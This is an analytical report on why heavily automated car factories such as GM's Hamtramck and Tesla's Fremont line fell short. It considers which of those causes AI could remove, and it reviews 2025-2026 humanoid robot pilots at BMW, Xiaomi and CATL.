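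Between 1986 and 1991, the plant's defects per vehicle fell by 73 percent and its productivity rose by 65 percent. But these figures come from IndustryWeek's profile of the plant, which the magazine had given an award, and they start from a very bad year. A plant that goes from half its capacity to full capacity with the same number of workers raises output per worker by 100 percent. A 65 percent gain is therefore what one might expect from a plant that had mostly recovered, rather than one that had exceeded its original plan. The gain is also unlikely to have been typical of GM, since Lieberman and Dhawan found that productivity fell across the company's plants in roughly the same years.

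GM kept using robots afterward. The Lansing Grand River plant, which it opened in Michigan in 2002, had 338 programmable welding robots in its body shop alone, more than the entire Hamtramck plant had in 1985. It had little more than half of Hamtramck's floor space, and Weber (2026), in *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*, reports that it cost about half as much as other factories of similar size. Its designers put final assembly in a separate building with wide aisles and good light for the workers. Weber also reports that GM still uses the Hamtramck site, now called Factory Zero, where it recently installed collaborative robots, which are designed to work near people.

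### Tesla's plan for a line without people

Musk's plans were more ambitious than anything GM attempted at Hamtramck. In 2016 he told investors that Tesla would develop its factory in three stages, with fewer people in each, until it looked like an "alien dreadnought". Workers would maintain and upgrade the machines and deal with anomalies, but they would not work on the line, because people there would slow it to "people speed". MIT Technology Review's *Tesla’s Next Broken Promise* described the plan at the time and disputed its dates.

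Tesla had promised to deliver 500,000 vehicles in 2018, two years sooner than it had forecast, and about a million in 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, a typical car production line made about 60 cars an hour. On two shifts it could produce somewhat more than 250,000 a year if nothing went wrong, but shortages, breakdowns and design changes usually reduced that to between 100,000 and 150,000. To meet its 2018 target, Tesla would have needed at least three ordinary lines or a single line that was much more productive.

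Most of the growth was to come from the Model 3, a cheaper car that Tesla began making at its plant in Fremont, California, in 2017. Bloomberg's *‘Words Fail Me. It’s Insanity.’* (2018) reports that Musk had expected to make 100,000 to 200,000 of them in the second half of that year, an average of about 4,000 to 8,000 a week. The actual figures below for 2017 and March 2018 come from *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018), and the later ones come from Tesla.

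| Period | Target or forecast for the Model 3 | Cars made |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2017 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 2,685 |
| One week at the end of March 2018 | 2,500 | 2,020 |
| Last seven days of June 2018 | 5,000 | 5,031 |
| Average week, July to September 2018 | Not comparable | About 4,300 |

When Tesla reached 5,000 a week in June 2018, it was at least six months behind Musk's original forecast. With any normal ramp-up, even the low end of that forecast would have required Tesla to pass 5,000 a week before the end of 2017. Tesla was even further from meeting its promise of 500,000 vehicles. In the second quarter of 2018, its most productive until then, it made 53,339 vehicles of all models, or 43 percent of the rate it needed.

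### Conveyors, battery modules and a tent

The worst delay was in Nevada, where Tesla assembled battery cells into modules and modules into packs. Greentech Media's *Tesla Confident in Model 3 Ramp-Up Target* (2018) identifies the module line as the main bottleneck. By the spring of 2018, Tesla considered the problem largely solved and could make more than 3,000 packs a week, still well short of 5,000.

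At Tesla's Fremont factory, an elaborate network of conveyors carried parts to the line. In February 2018 Musk told analysts it was probably the most sophisticated system of its kind in the world. In April he told CBS it had not worked and Tesla had removed all of it. Tesla also stopped production several times to repair or change automated equipment, and planned more stoppages that spring to prepare for building 5,000 cars a week, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018).

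Musk admitted on April 13, the day CBS broadcast the interview, that excessive automation had been a mistake. He also said Tesla had put too much new technology into the car at once. Tesla made a narrower admission in its *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018), acknowledging that it had added "too much automation too quickly" and had brought in manual or semi-automated work on parts of the battery module line, part of the system for moving materials, and two steps of final assembly. It called the change temporary and still expected full automation to take over eventually.

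A retreat on just two steps of final assembly can matter because two bad stations can hold up a whole line. Tesla wrote in *TSLA Update Letter 2018 2Q* (2018) that it had realized that spring that the main assembly line would probably limit production unless it fixed certain problems there.

Tesla's solution was to build a second assembly line in a 137,250-square-foot tent on the factory grounds. It applied for a building permit on June 7, and on June 16 Musk announced that the company had built the entire line in three weeks, using spare equipment. Tesla told Brian Johnson, an analyst at Barclays, that work there would begin entirely by hand and be automated in steps. The company was relying on workers to increase production less than two years after Musk had said that people would slow a line down.

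Manufacturing experts thought the tent was absurd. Max Warburton, a financial analyst who had compared car plants around the world, told Bloomberg that the main line could not build cars as planned and had no room for people to do the work of the broken robots. He predicted that the cars' quality would be shockingly poor. The production figures support only part of this. Tesla (2018) announced on July 2 that it had reached 5,000 cars in a week, and attributed roughly 20 percent of them to the tent. Tesla would have missed its target without those 1,000 or so cars, but the main line still made about 4,000. Tesla also reported that the tent's quality was as good as the main line's, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

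A record week can overstate a factory's normal output, because managers can prepare for it and postpone other work. According to Tesla (2018), the factory averaged roughly 4,300 cars a week over the next three months, excluding planned shutdowns, which was 14 percent below the target. That was still enough for a quarterly profit of $312 million and a gross margin of more than 20 percent on the Model 3. Tesla therefore recovered quickly, and the people it had brought in did not make the car unprofitable.

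Tesla had wanted to outproduce ordinary factories by removing people. With two assembly lines, one of them largely manual, it briefly made 5,000 cars a week, a rate of about 250,000 a year. That is close to the most an ordinary line could make on two shifts, according to MIT Technology Review.

At Tesla's annual meeting on June 5, 2018, Musk told shareholders that one of the company's biggest mistakes had been to automate tasks that were "super easy for a person to do" and very hard for a robot. *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla's Model 3 Production Delays* (Wieczner, 2018) reports that Tesla had begun to concentrate on automating the assembly tasks that people found most difficult or that were most likely to injure them. In its letter to investors, Tesla had treated manual work as a stopgap, but if it automated only those tasks, it would keep people on the line indefinitely.

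### What Musk told shareholders in 2026

Tesla now wants to manufacture a robot that might do those easy tasks. In January 2026, Musk warned that early production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and of the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). Nine months later, Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla had started making Optimus at Fremont and might ship some to customers in 2027.

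At Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk told shareholders that a robot for demonstrations is comparatively easy to make, according to *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), a record of the meeting by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The hard part, he said, is making one that works reliably for a long time in the real world without engineers looking after it. Hands are a particular problem because they must be both dexterous and durable, and they can't heal as human hands do. KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* recounts that shortly before the meeting, Musk told investors that a robotic hand must survive heavy wear yet be soft enough to pick up delicate things.

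Musk also thinks scaling up production of the robot is far harder than designing it, because almost every component is new (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). One shareholder pointed out that a million humanoids would need many millions of precision gears. Musk answered that Tesla was inventing new ways to make them, and claimed that some were more than ten times as efficient as existing methods. He expects Tesla to be making a very useful robot at scale by about the fourth quarter of 2027. He also expects the Fremont line to produce a million a year eventually, but set no date.

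These remarks are about the robot's limits, and Musk did not withdraw his hopes for the factory. His long-term aim is to finish a Cybercab every ten or even five seconds, while an ordinary line finishes one car a minute. Unless Tesla splits the work among parallel lines, each station would have at most ten seconds for its task, which is too little time for a person to fit much to a car. Musk seems to still think people are too slow for the line, even after Tesla's experience in 2018. He does expect Tesla's headcount to grow considerably, but his example was software engineers, so this is poor evidence about how many people will work on the factory floor.

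"I think I do have an issue with time," Musk told shareholders in 2018, adding that what he predicted nearly always happened, only later. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week within months, but it has not built the production line without people that he predicted.

### Plants where the robots caused less trouble

Other plants were also heavily automated at the time of the famous failures. GM's plant at Lordstown, Ohio, had a reputation as the most automated car plant in the world when it opened in 1970. Its machines, including 26 robots, did more than 90 percent of the body welding, compared with 20 to 40 percent at other plants. The line could build more than 100 cars an hour, while others built 55 to 60. Weber reports that the automation was a success but that the plant suffered repeated stoppages and then a bitter strike. He doesn't connect the strike to the speed of the line, but at 100 cars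 an hour each worker has 36 seconds per car, which would be an obvious grievance. GM was still using Lordstown in 2008, when it was among the company's most productive plants.

Buick City, in Flint, Michigan, is a closer comparison with Hamtramck. GM began rebuilding this group of old factories in 1983, at a cost of $300 million according to Weber and $400 million according to the University of Texas, and installed 250 robots, almost exactly as many as at Hamtramck. Driverless carts supplied the assembly lines there too. Managers cut the stock of parts from five or six days' worth to four hours' worth. The plant later became a world leader in quality and won a top award from the research firm J.D. Power in 1999, the year it built its last car. Weber was writing to celebrate GM's centenary, so he may have left out some early difficulties. Even so, GM put about the same number of robots into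 two plants within a few years of each other and got very different results, so the number of robots cannot by itself explain what went wrong at Hamtramck.

Outside the car industry, Adidas and Stanley Black & Decker closed their automated plants outright, as GM did at Saginaw.

### Delay, partial retreat and abandonment

GM at Hamtramck and Tesla at Fremont came much closer to their goals for output than to their goals for automation. Hamtramck became a productive plant, and Tesla reached its 5,000 cars a week, but only after each company had given up some automation. This history is therefore stronger evidence against forecasts that require factories to run without people, such as Binder's, than against forecasts that require a great many robots by 2030 but allow people to help build them, such as Denain and Rivière's.

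The table sorts the episodes by how they ended. A delay means the company reached its goal, or came close, after a bad start. In a partial retreat, the company kept the plant and most of the automation but removed the parts that failed. In an abandonment, it gave up the plant or the system. Hamtramck and Tesla appear more than once because parts of each project ended differently.

| Outcome | Project | Goal | What happened | How it ended |
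|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hamtramck's output | Full capacity, from 1985 | Half of capacity after one year | Productivity up 65 percent between 1986 and 1991 |
| Delay | Tesla's Model 3 output | 100,000 to 200,000 cars in late 2017, then 5,000 a week | 2,685 cars in late 2017 | 5,031 cars in the last week of June 2018, then an average of about 4,300 |
| Partial retreat | Hamtramck's equipment | A showcase of advanced automation | Stopped lines, faulty software, misdirected robots | GM removed unproved technology and involved workers in design |
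| Partial retreat | Tesla's battery modules and final assembly | Full automation | Bottlenecks in Nevada and Fremont | Manual work in selected steps, and a second assembly line that began by hand |
| Abandonment | GM's Saginaw axle plant | Lights-out production, from 1986 | Quick changes between designs, but never lights-out | GM closed it in August 1992 |
| Abandonment | Tesla's conveyor network | Automated delivery of parts to the line | It did not work | Tesla had removed it by April 2018 |

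## Why did those factories fail, and which causes could AI remove?

Buick City had about as many robots as Hamtramck but didn't become notorious, so the robots' limited abilities can't be the whole explanation. The faults at GM and Tesla fall into five groups, and AI would help much more with some than with others. It would help most where machines could not see what they were doing or where engineers took too long to program them. Some manufacturers using ordinary robots had already overcome bad product design and bad management in the 1980s.

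| Cause | Example from the record | What capable AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could not see or handle variation | GM's robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs | Most of it, if the robots can also correct the error physically |
| Programming was slow and costly | Hamtramck's line stood still while technicians looked for software errors | Most of the engineering time, but not the repairs |
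| Too many new systems started at once | Hamtramck's carts, paint robots and welders all failed as the line sped up | Part of it, through simulation and faster diagnosis |
| Products did not suit machines | Tesla put back manual work in final assembly | AI could redesign the parts, but factories would have to test them |
| Managers handled workers, suppliers and quality badly | GM's old Fremont plant needed about twice as much labor per car as its successor | Uncertain, because GM knew of better methods and didn't adopt them |

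Many faults had more than one cause. Lean Blog says that robots put Buick Riviera bumpers on Cadillac Sevilles because they could not tell the models apart. A camera with image recognition would prevent that. But the plant's computers were also sending machines the wrong instructions, and a robot with the right instructions doesn't need to recognize the car.

### Machines that could not see

GM's robots also smashed windshields they were supposed to install, and some of its automatic welders welded car doors shut, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Coding Error Sends 2019 Subaru Ascents to the Car Crusher*. A robot that repeats a fixed motion pushes just as hard when the glass is two centimeters out of place. A robot that could see and feel the glass could stop or adjust.

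Better perception would also keep small errors from accumulating. IMD describes how a worn floor, a broken wheel or a slightly misplaced part can leave the next robot reaching for a component that isn't there. A robot with good vision could find the component, though someone would still have to replace the broken wheel.

Some machines were unreliable for reasons other than poor perception. MacDuffie and Pil (1996), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, surveyed 88 car plants in 1993 and 1994 and found some working overtime or a third shift because certain machines had failure rates as high as 30 percent. Plants were removing equipment that mounted tires and fitted doors. MacDuffie and Pil blamed poor equipment design and inexperience with maintenance. After a decade of expensive attempts by Volkswagen, Fiat and GM, machines did only 1 to 2 percent of the work in final assembly. Those that took over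 whole tasks often needed so much maintenance that they saved little labor.

Binder expects reliability to matter less once AI is in control. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, he argues that a process can fail once in a thousand times if the AI system notices and directs the robots to fix the problem. Whether that is good enough depends on how long the fix takes. A hypothetical line with 100 stations that makes 60 cars an hour, with no spare stock between stations, would perform 6,000 tasks an hour, and six would fail. If each failure stopped the line for five minutes, 60 cars would take 90 minutes and the plant would lose a third of its output. If robots could clear each fault in one minute, it would lose only 9 percent. Fast recovery can therefore make up for imperfect reliability, but it requires robots that can reach into a jammed station and free it quickly.

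### AI as the factory's engineer

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, integrating a robot arm, which means fitting it with tools, programming it and connecting it to the rest of the line, costs several times as much as the arm itself. Manufacturers have therefore used robots mostly for large volumes of nearly identical work. Suppose, hypothetically, that an arm costs $50,000 and its integration costs $150,000, of which $100,000 pays for engineers' time. If AI did the engineering for almost nothing, the installed robot would cost about half as much. Many more uses would then be worthwhile, but the company would still have to buy the tools, safety fences and part feeders.

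AI can clearly write software. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Mistakes in factory code are harder to fix, because a programmer can't undo a bad weld. An error in a robot's code left welds out of some 2019-model Subaru Ascents, and IEEE Spectrum reports that Subaru found the problem only when a routine sample inspection turned up an affected car. If AI writes and changes such code much faster, inspection will have to get faster too.

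Assembly's *Robotics Review* describes an AI-driven system from Inovision that checks cars for paint flaws larger than 0.2 millimeters as they move down the line, whereas most automated systems require each car to stop. A forecaster can't infer from this product specification how many defects or stoppages a plant avoided, or how much sooner it reached its planned output.

At Hamtramck, an AI engineer might have saved most of the time that GM lost to diagnosis. Ars Technica's *Experts say Tesla has repeated car industry mistakes from the 1980s*, written in the spring of 2018, quotes an account from *Comeback*, a book on the carmakers. When a huge welding machine crushed a car body or stopped working, the whole line stopped, and workers stood around while managers called in the robot contractor's technicians. An AI system would not have to travel to the plant, and it could read the monitoring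 data that overwhelmed GM's workers. If technicians needed two hours to arrive, an hour to find the fault and an hour to replace a part (these figures are also invented), AI could cut the four-hour stoppage to little more than one hour. Cutting it further would require a faster way to replace the part.

### Too many new systems at once

GM would have had fewer faults to diagnose if it had not started all its new automation at once. According to an account quoted in Ars Technica, GM could have introduced a few robots at a time, with spare equipment to cover for them while engineers fixed the inevitable problems, but it relied on everything working immediately. The University of Texas summary of press reports adds that GM's system for letting machines communicate was far behind schedule. The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* contrasts GM with Ford and Chrysler, which were close to bankruptcy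 in the early 1980s, could not afford to automate so quickly, and avoided GM's troubles.

AI could simulate a production line before anyone builds it and show that two robots would collide or that one station is too slow. But Hamtramck's carts and paint robots malfunctioned during attempts to speed up the line. A simulation would predict such faults only if it included whatever caused them, such as a slipping wheel or a delayed signal. Engineers find the rest by running the plant. AI can greatly speed up their analysis of a month-long trial, but the trial still takes a month. A late delivery can also stop a line even when every robot works.

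An industrial explosion would make this problem more common, because companies would be starting many new plants at once. They could limit it by building copies of the same plant. A company that builds 50 copies can do most of the debugging at the first, as long as the product and the suppliers stay the same. The record includes one good test of copying a factory, at a plant that GM half owned.

### NUMMI: a better plant with fewer machines

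New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, was a joint venture between GM and Toyota. It began making cars in December 1984 in Fremont, California, in a factory that GM had closed in 1982 and Tesla later took over. Toyota designed the cars and ran the plant as a close copy of its Takaoka plant in Japan. About 85 percent of the workers had worked at the old GM plant, where 20 to 25 percent of the workforce had typically been absent.

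Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, describes NUMMI as relatively low-tech, but it was low-tech only by the standards of a car plant, with 170 robots in its body shop. Mark Hogan, the senior GM manager there, estimated that NUMMI was 10 to 20 percent less automated than a typical GM compact-car plant. He explained that Toyota preferred to perfect small automated cells and expand them gradually.

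Adler takes his productivity figures from John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI. The corrected figures account for differences in car size, options, number of welds, welding automation and workers' breaks.

| Plant | Labor hours per car | Corrected hours per car |
|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham, Massachusetts | 40.7 | 30.8 |
| GM Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 | 29.1 |
| NUMMI, 1986 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
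| Toyota Takaoka, Japan | 18.0 | 18.0 |

Adler prints 48.5 as the corrected total for GM Fremont, but the hourly and salaried hours he gives add up to 29.1. The corrections remove roughly half of NUMMI's lead. The two GM plants still needed about 50 to 60 percent more labor per car than NUMMI, and their cars were less reliable.

The NUMMI comparison is weaker evidence against high technology than people often take it to be. Krafcik chose Framingham because its product and equipment were fairly similar to NUMMI's, so it was not one of GM's showcases. Adler writes that by 1986 NUMMI was more productive than any other GM plant, which would include Hamtramck, but Hamtramck was then close to its worst. The University of Texas claims only that NUMMI matched GM's high-technology factories. Even a tie would reflect badly on GM, because those factories had much more equipment.

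The car's design may also explain part of NUMMI's productivity. NUMMI's first model, the Chevrolet Nova, was a renamed Toyota Corolla that was already in production in Japan, so Toyota had already fixed most of the features that made it hard to build. Adler argues that the car can't explain everything because NUMMI came so close to Takaoka's productivity. That argument is weak because Takaoka also built Toyota designs. The comparison shows that former GM workers could do about as well as Toyota's, but not how well they would have done building a Toyota design under GM's managers.

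Workers' fear of another closure may have helped too. About 40 percent of those who lost their jobs at GM Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983, and some NUMMI workers told Adler that managers played on this fear. The union's bargaining chairman, George Nano, replied that many other plants had closed without any such improvement, because their managers never changed their approach.

Adler and a colleague later compared NUMMI with a Volvo plant. A critic objected in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* that NUMMI's workers would have looked much less productive assembling Volvos, and that the plants also differed in the precision of their parts, how fully they used their capacity, and how much experience they had with their methods. The same objections apply to comparisons with GM.

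Hours per car count only labor, while a forecast of an industrial explosion depends on what a plant produces per dollar of equipment. NUMMI could look quite bad on that measure. Its Nova sold poorly, the plant used only 58.6 percent of its capacity in 1988, and it had not broken even by 1991.

### Management and automation in 62 plants

*Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992), a larger comparison, gives a better idea of how much management matters. It covered 62 car plants around the world and separated traditional mass production from lean production, Toyota's approach. A lean plant keeps little spare stock, so that faults show up quickly, and trains its workers to fix them. The table gives average labor hours per car and defects per 100 cars.

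| | Less automated plants | More automated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 41 hours, 104 defects | 30 hours, 79 defects |
| Lean production | 35 hours, 73 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that a plant needs lean production to use high levels of automation effectively, but their averages support a milder conclusion. More automated plants used 11 fewer hours per car than less automated ones under mass production, and 13 fewer under lean production, so traditional management seems to have wasted some, but far from all, of the benefit of automation. The average for lean plants with little automation is unreliable because there were very few of them. The "more automated" group also includes plants that automated as little as about 24 percent of production steps, which is far from full automation.

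Carmakers became better at automation without any great advance in machine intelligence. In 1989, plants with more automation did not have fewer defects, after adjusting for other differences between plants, but by 1993 and 1994 they had fewer. MacDuffie and Pil suspect that companies had learned to use their machines and removed the ones that caused the most trouble.

### What GM could not photograph

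GM had access to all of NUMMI's methods but took more than two decades to adopt them consistently. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) retells a story about a GM manager whose superior ordered him to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. The manager knew this wouldn't work, because he couldn't photograph the workers' motivation or their relationship with management.

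AI might remove this obstacle. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that a company could copy what an AI system has learned as many times as it needs. If the knowledge of how to run a plant is in software, the company can install it along with the machines. This is probably the best reason to expect automated factories to spread more easily than Toyota's methods did, though no company has tried this with a whole car plant.

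Automation would also remove the people NUMMI depended on to improve how work was done. The old GM plant had 82 industrial engineers who decided how workers should do their jobs. NUMMI had none, because teams of workers wrote and revised the instructions themselves, and more than 70 percent of workers made suggestions each year. A factory without people would need AI that could find the improvements those workers found, as well as robots to do their manual work.

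Someone also has to act on the faults a system detects. Carlos Romero, a NUMMI worker, told Adler that oil had dripped on his head for over a year while his American managers ignored his complaints. He then showed the leak to a Japanese visitor, and workers sealed it the next day. The managers already knew about the leak, so an AI system that only reported faults would have made no difference.

Purchased parts made up about 70 percent of GM's costs and direct labor about 10 percent, according to Helper and Henderson. Parts from Japanese suppliers had roughly a tenth as many defects as parts from American ones. The difference depended partly on the customer. Between 1990 and 1996, American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and US carmakers cut defects by 50 percent on average for Toyota, but by only 26 percent for their largest US customer. A robot with excellent vision can reject a faulty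 part, but the factory still needs a good one from the supplier to finish the car.

### Is hardware the bottleneck?

"Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation," Binder writes. He cites the long history of remote manipulators and what people can do with poor hands. Amputees farm and weld with prostheses made of two rigid hooks, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* adds that people with anesthetized fingertips can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. These are good examples of intelligence making up for crude equipment. But Binder concedes that people who work this way may be slow and clumsy, which would matter on a final assembly line, where each task gets about a minute.

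Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* takes the opposite view. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 and the Shadow hand, a well-known research model, only 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands the article cites for comparison have 17 and 94 sensors. Better hands will need new materials and motors. AI could propose designs, but the article argues that simulation can't fully replace testing how a sensor holds up after a month of intense use.

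Binder answers the concern about strength well by noting that engineers can bolt a tool such as a wrench directly to a factory robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip it. His answer on wiring is weaker, since he acknowledges that no machine can yet route a wire harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car, from end to end. Cables have no fixed shape, and almost every harness is different. Wiring is also one of the hardest jobs in final assembly, where past automation did worst.

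Binder treats installing, maintaining and repairing equipment as a separate and harder problem than running a plant, because breakdowns are not routine and the work is often in cramped places. He estimates that a third of the tasks in a self-sustaining industrial economy require movement and dexterity, and that maintenance and repair occupations do 18 percent of that manual work. That is only about 6 percent of all tasks, but it includes clearing the jams that cut the imaginary 100-station line's output by a third. Binder's claim is therefore convincing for routine factory work, where the main doubts are about speed and durability, but much less convincing for maintenance and repair.

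### Changing the product instead of the robot

Binder says production requires dexterity because people designed every process around workers with hands. Peter Hochholdinger, whom Tesla hired to plan production of the Model 3, thought similarly in 2016. According to a report quoted by Ars Technica, he believed robots could do far more in car plants and were held back largely because many components suited human assemblers.

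GM's cars were often hard for people to assemble too. In a comment on Lean Blog, an engineer who worked with Hamtramck in the late 1980s recalled spending a day installing air-conditioning compressors. On V8 engines he could easily attach the hoses first, but V6 engines left no room for that, so he had to add them afterward and could not keep up with the line. Warranty records later showed three times as many hose leaks on the V6, and GM changed the design. A more dexterous robot might have coped with the old design, but the new one made the job easier for people and would have done so for robots.

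Toyota routinely designed cars that were easy to build. When eight carmakers ranked their competitors' cars for ease of manufacture, Toyota came first and GM tenth, and Adler reports that the rankings correlated strongly with the productivity of assembly plants. According to the University of Texas's *Ford's Approach*, Ford involved line workers in designing its Mondeo and solved potential problems before production began.

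Redesign can make a difficult task easier or eliminate it. Applying sealant to a car's joints to keep out water and noise takes a great deal of labor. MacDuffie and Pil found that some plants had bought robots for the job, while others had redesigned the body panels to need less sealant. Many plants had also begun taking the doors off each car at the start of final assembly and putting them back later, which gives people and machines more room to work inside. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* suggests replacing peel-and-stick gaskets, which are awkward for a robot, with a bead of material that a robot can squeeze out. Binder has also tried designing for robots from the start. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites his plan for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labor could build.

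Cheap AI engineering should make such redesigns much more common, because a company could afford to reconsider thousands of parts. The company would still have to make and test the new parts to find out whether they fit together, keep out the rain and survive a crash. NUMMI's Nova was also easy to build partly because Toyota had already been building it, an advantage that a car redesigned for robots would lack.

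## How well can AI-controlled robots now do the manual work that defeated earlier machines?

AI-controlled robots can now load rigid parts into machines on working car lines. In the best published case, they fail about twice as often as people. Workers still fit most flexible parts in car plants, and even Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, doesn't expect its humanoids to assemble parts until about 2030.

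### From programmed motion to learned control

A conventional industrial robot repeats a list of positions. To have an arm fit hoses in the washing-machine plant, an engineer would guide it to the hose rack and store that position, then move it above the cabinet and store that one, and so on. Sensors can trigger corrections, but only ones the engineer has thought of. If somebody moves the rack, or a new model has its water inlet on the other side, an engineer has to change the list.

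Lu Peng, the director of final assembly technology at the Chinese carmaker FAW, says in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) that conventional automated machines usually suit a single situation and cope badly with the constant changes in final assembly. Cang Yu, a vice president of the robot maker Galaxy General, says that two carmakers may order battery packs with the same specification but want the label in different places. Refitting the equipment can take so long that the next model arrives before the refit has paid for itself. Cang has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company sells the alternative. Ordinary robots have also become easier to reprogram. The Economist reports that Foxconn switched robots from fitting iPhone home buttons to installing microchips.

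Learned control replaces the list of positions with a model trained on data. The model receives camera images of the workspace, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "fit the hose". It calculates a short series of motor commands, the motors carry them out, and the cycle repeats with new images, typically several times a second. Because each series depends on the latest images, the movement changes if the hose has slipped two centimeters. Engineers call this kind of model a vision-language-action model. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, uses one in its factory trials and adds a second model that adjusts the robot's grip by touch, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026).

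Training often begins with demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. Engineers then train a model to produce nearly the same commands from the same images. Boston Dynamics trains its humanoid robot, Atlas, with remote operators at a center at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). Collecting demonstrations is slow because each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time.

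A model that has only copied people can also fail after a small mistake, because the demonstrators never made that mistake and so never showed how to recover from it. Practice fills this gap, as the robot attempts the task repeatedly and training reinforces whatever led to success. A Tesla executive said the company's Optimus robot learns first from human data and then from extensive practice in simulation and the real world (胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). Tesla has no fleet of robots gathering data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks in an "Optimus Academy" (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

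Practice in simulation works much better for some skills than for others. In August 2026, humanoids beat human records in the 100, 400 and 1,500 meters and the high jump, but they were still having trouble getting into factories (Gasgoo, *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling*, 2026). One likely reason is that simulators can reproduce a foot striking a track far more accurately than a cable bending around a bracket. The Economist notes that simulations used to break down whenever the lighting or an object's shape changed, and that larger AI models may help.

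The clearest test of learned control in unfamiliar surroundings took place in homes. In September 2026 the American robot maker Figure reported on robots that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never worked in. The robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent when the model was trained without Figure's large collection of data on human behavior (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Figure ran the test itself, but it kept the rest of the training the same, so the gain probably came from the data.

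A robot's success rate for a whole chore is much lower than its success rate for each action. If making a bed takes 20 actions and any failure spoils the result, a 56 percent success rate for the chore means about 97 percent per action, and 9 percent means about 89 percent. A factory robot has to do better than that, and it should be able to, because it works in the same place every day.

### What robots have done on working lines

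Figure's robots have the longest published record of any humanoid on a car line. Two of them worked in a pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The pilot lasted 11 months according to Assembly Magazine (2025) and ten according to BMW. The robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts. The robots had to place parts to within five millimeters in two seconds.

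Figure wanted the robot to load three parts in 37 seconds, within a total cycle of 84 seconds, to load all three correctly more than 99 percent of the time, and to work a full shift without anyone having to pause or reset it. Figure's report leaves out how often the robots met these targets, although its engineers must have the numbers.

A rough calculation from the totals suggests that the robots did not work at full pace for all 1,250 hours. At three parts a load, 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, or one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that is one load every 150 seconds, while the station required one every 84 seconds. The robots did about 56 percent of the loads the station would have needed if it had run without stopping. The shortfall may have little to do with the robots, because lines stop for many reasons and the hours may include testing.

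Fortune (2025) found in April that the partnership with BMW was far more modest than Figure's publicity suggested. Figure has since answered part of that criticism, because 1,250 hours is 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of working days. BMW Group says the move from the laboratory to the plant went faster than it expected, although the company had to add safety barriers and partitions and improve the factory's 5G coverage. BMW was also far more cautious than GM had been at Hamtramck. It used two new robots at one station and kept conventional arms for the welding.

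In Xiaomi's first trial, which the company reported in March 2026, two humanoid robots worked for three hours at its electric car plant, picking nuts from an automatic feeder and placing them in a tightening fixture (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). They succeeded 90.2 percent of the time and kept to the line's 76-second cycle, which Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, described as the hardest part (TechRepublic, *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*). Three hours allow about 142 cycles, so if each cycle counted as one attempt, the robots failed about 14 times, or once every 13 minutes.

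TechNode (2026) reported that by July the success rate at the nut station had risen to 98 percent, one percentage point below that of human workers, which means the robots failed twice as often as people. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that Xiaomi did not report the cycle time, the hours run, the number of parts or how much the robots did without help. Without the cycle time, readers can't rule out that the robots reached 98 percent by taking longer over each nut, which could leave them no more useful than before.

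Two other Chinese deployments are closer to regular production. Galaxy General's robot passed acceptance testing at a plant of the battery maker CATL in March 2026. Customers normally do this testing before paying for equipment, so passing it is better evidence than a demonstration. Galaxy General says the robot has since replaced workers in handling and picking materials. Also since March, a Zhiyuan robot has worked on a battery line at SAIC-GM, GM's joint venture in China. Gasgoo reports that the robot positions itself to within a tenth of a millimeter and needs about two seconds per unit. That is fast, but it is hard to judge how useful the speed is without a failure rate.

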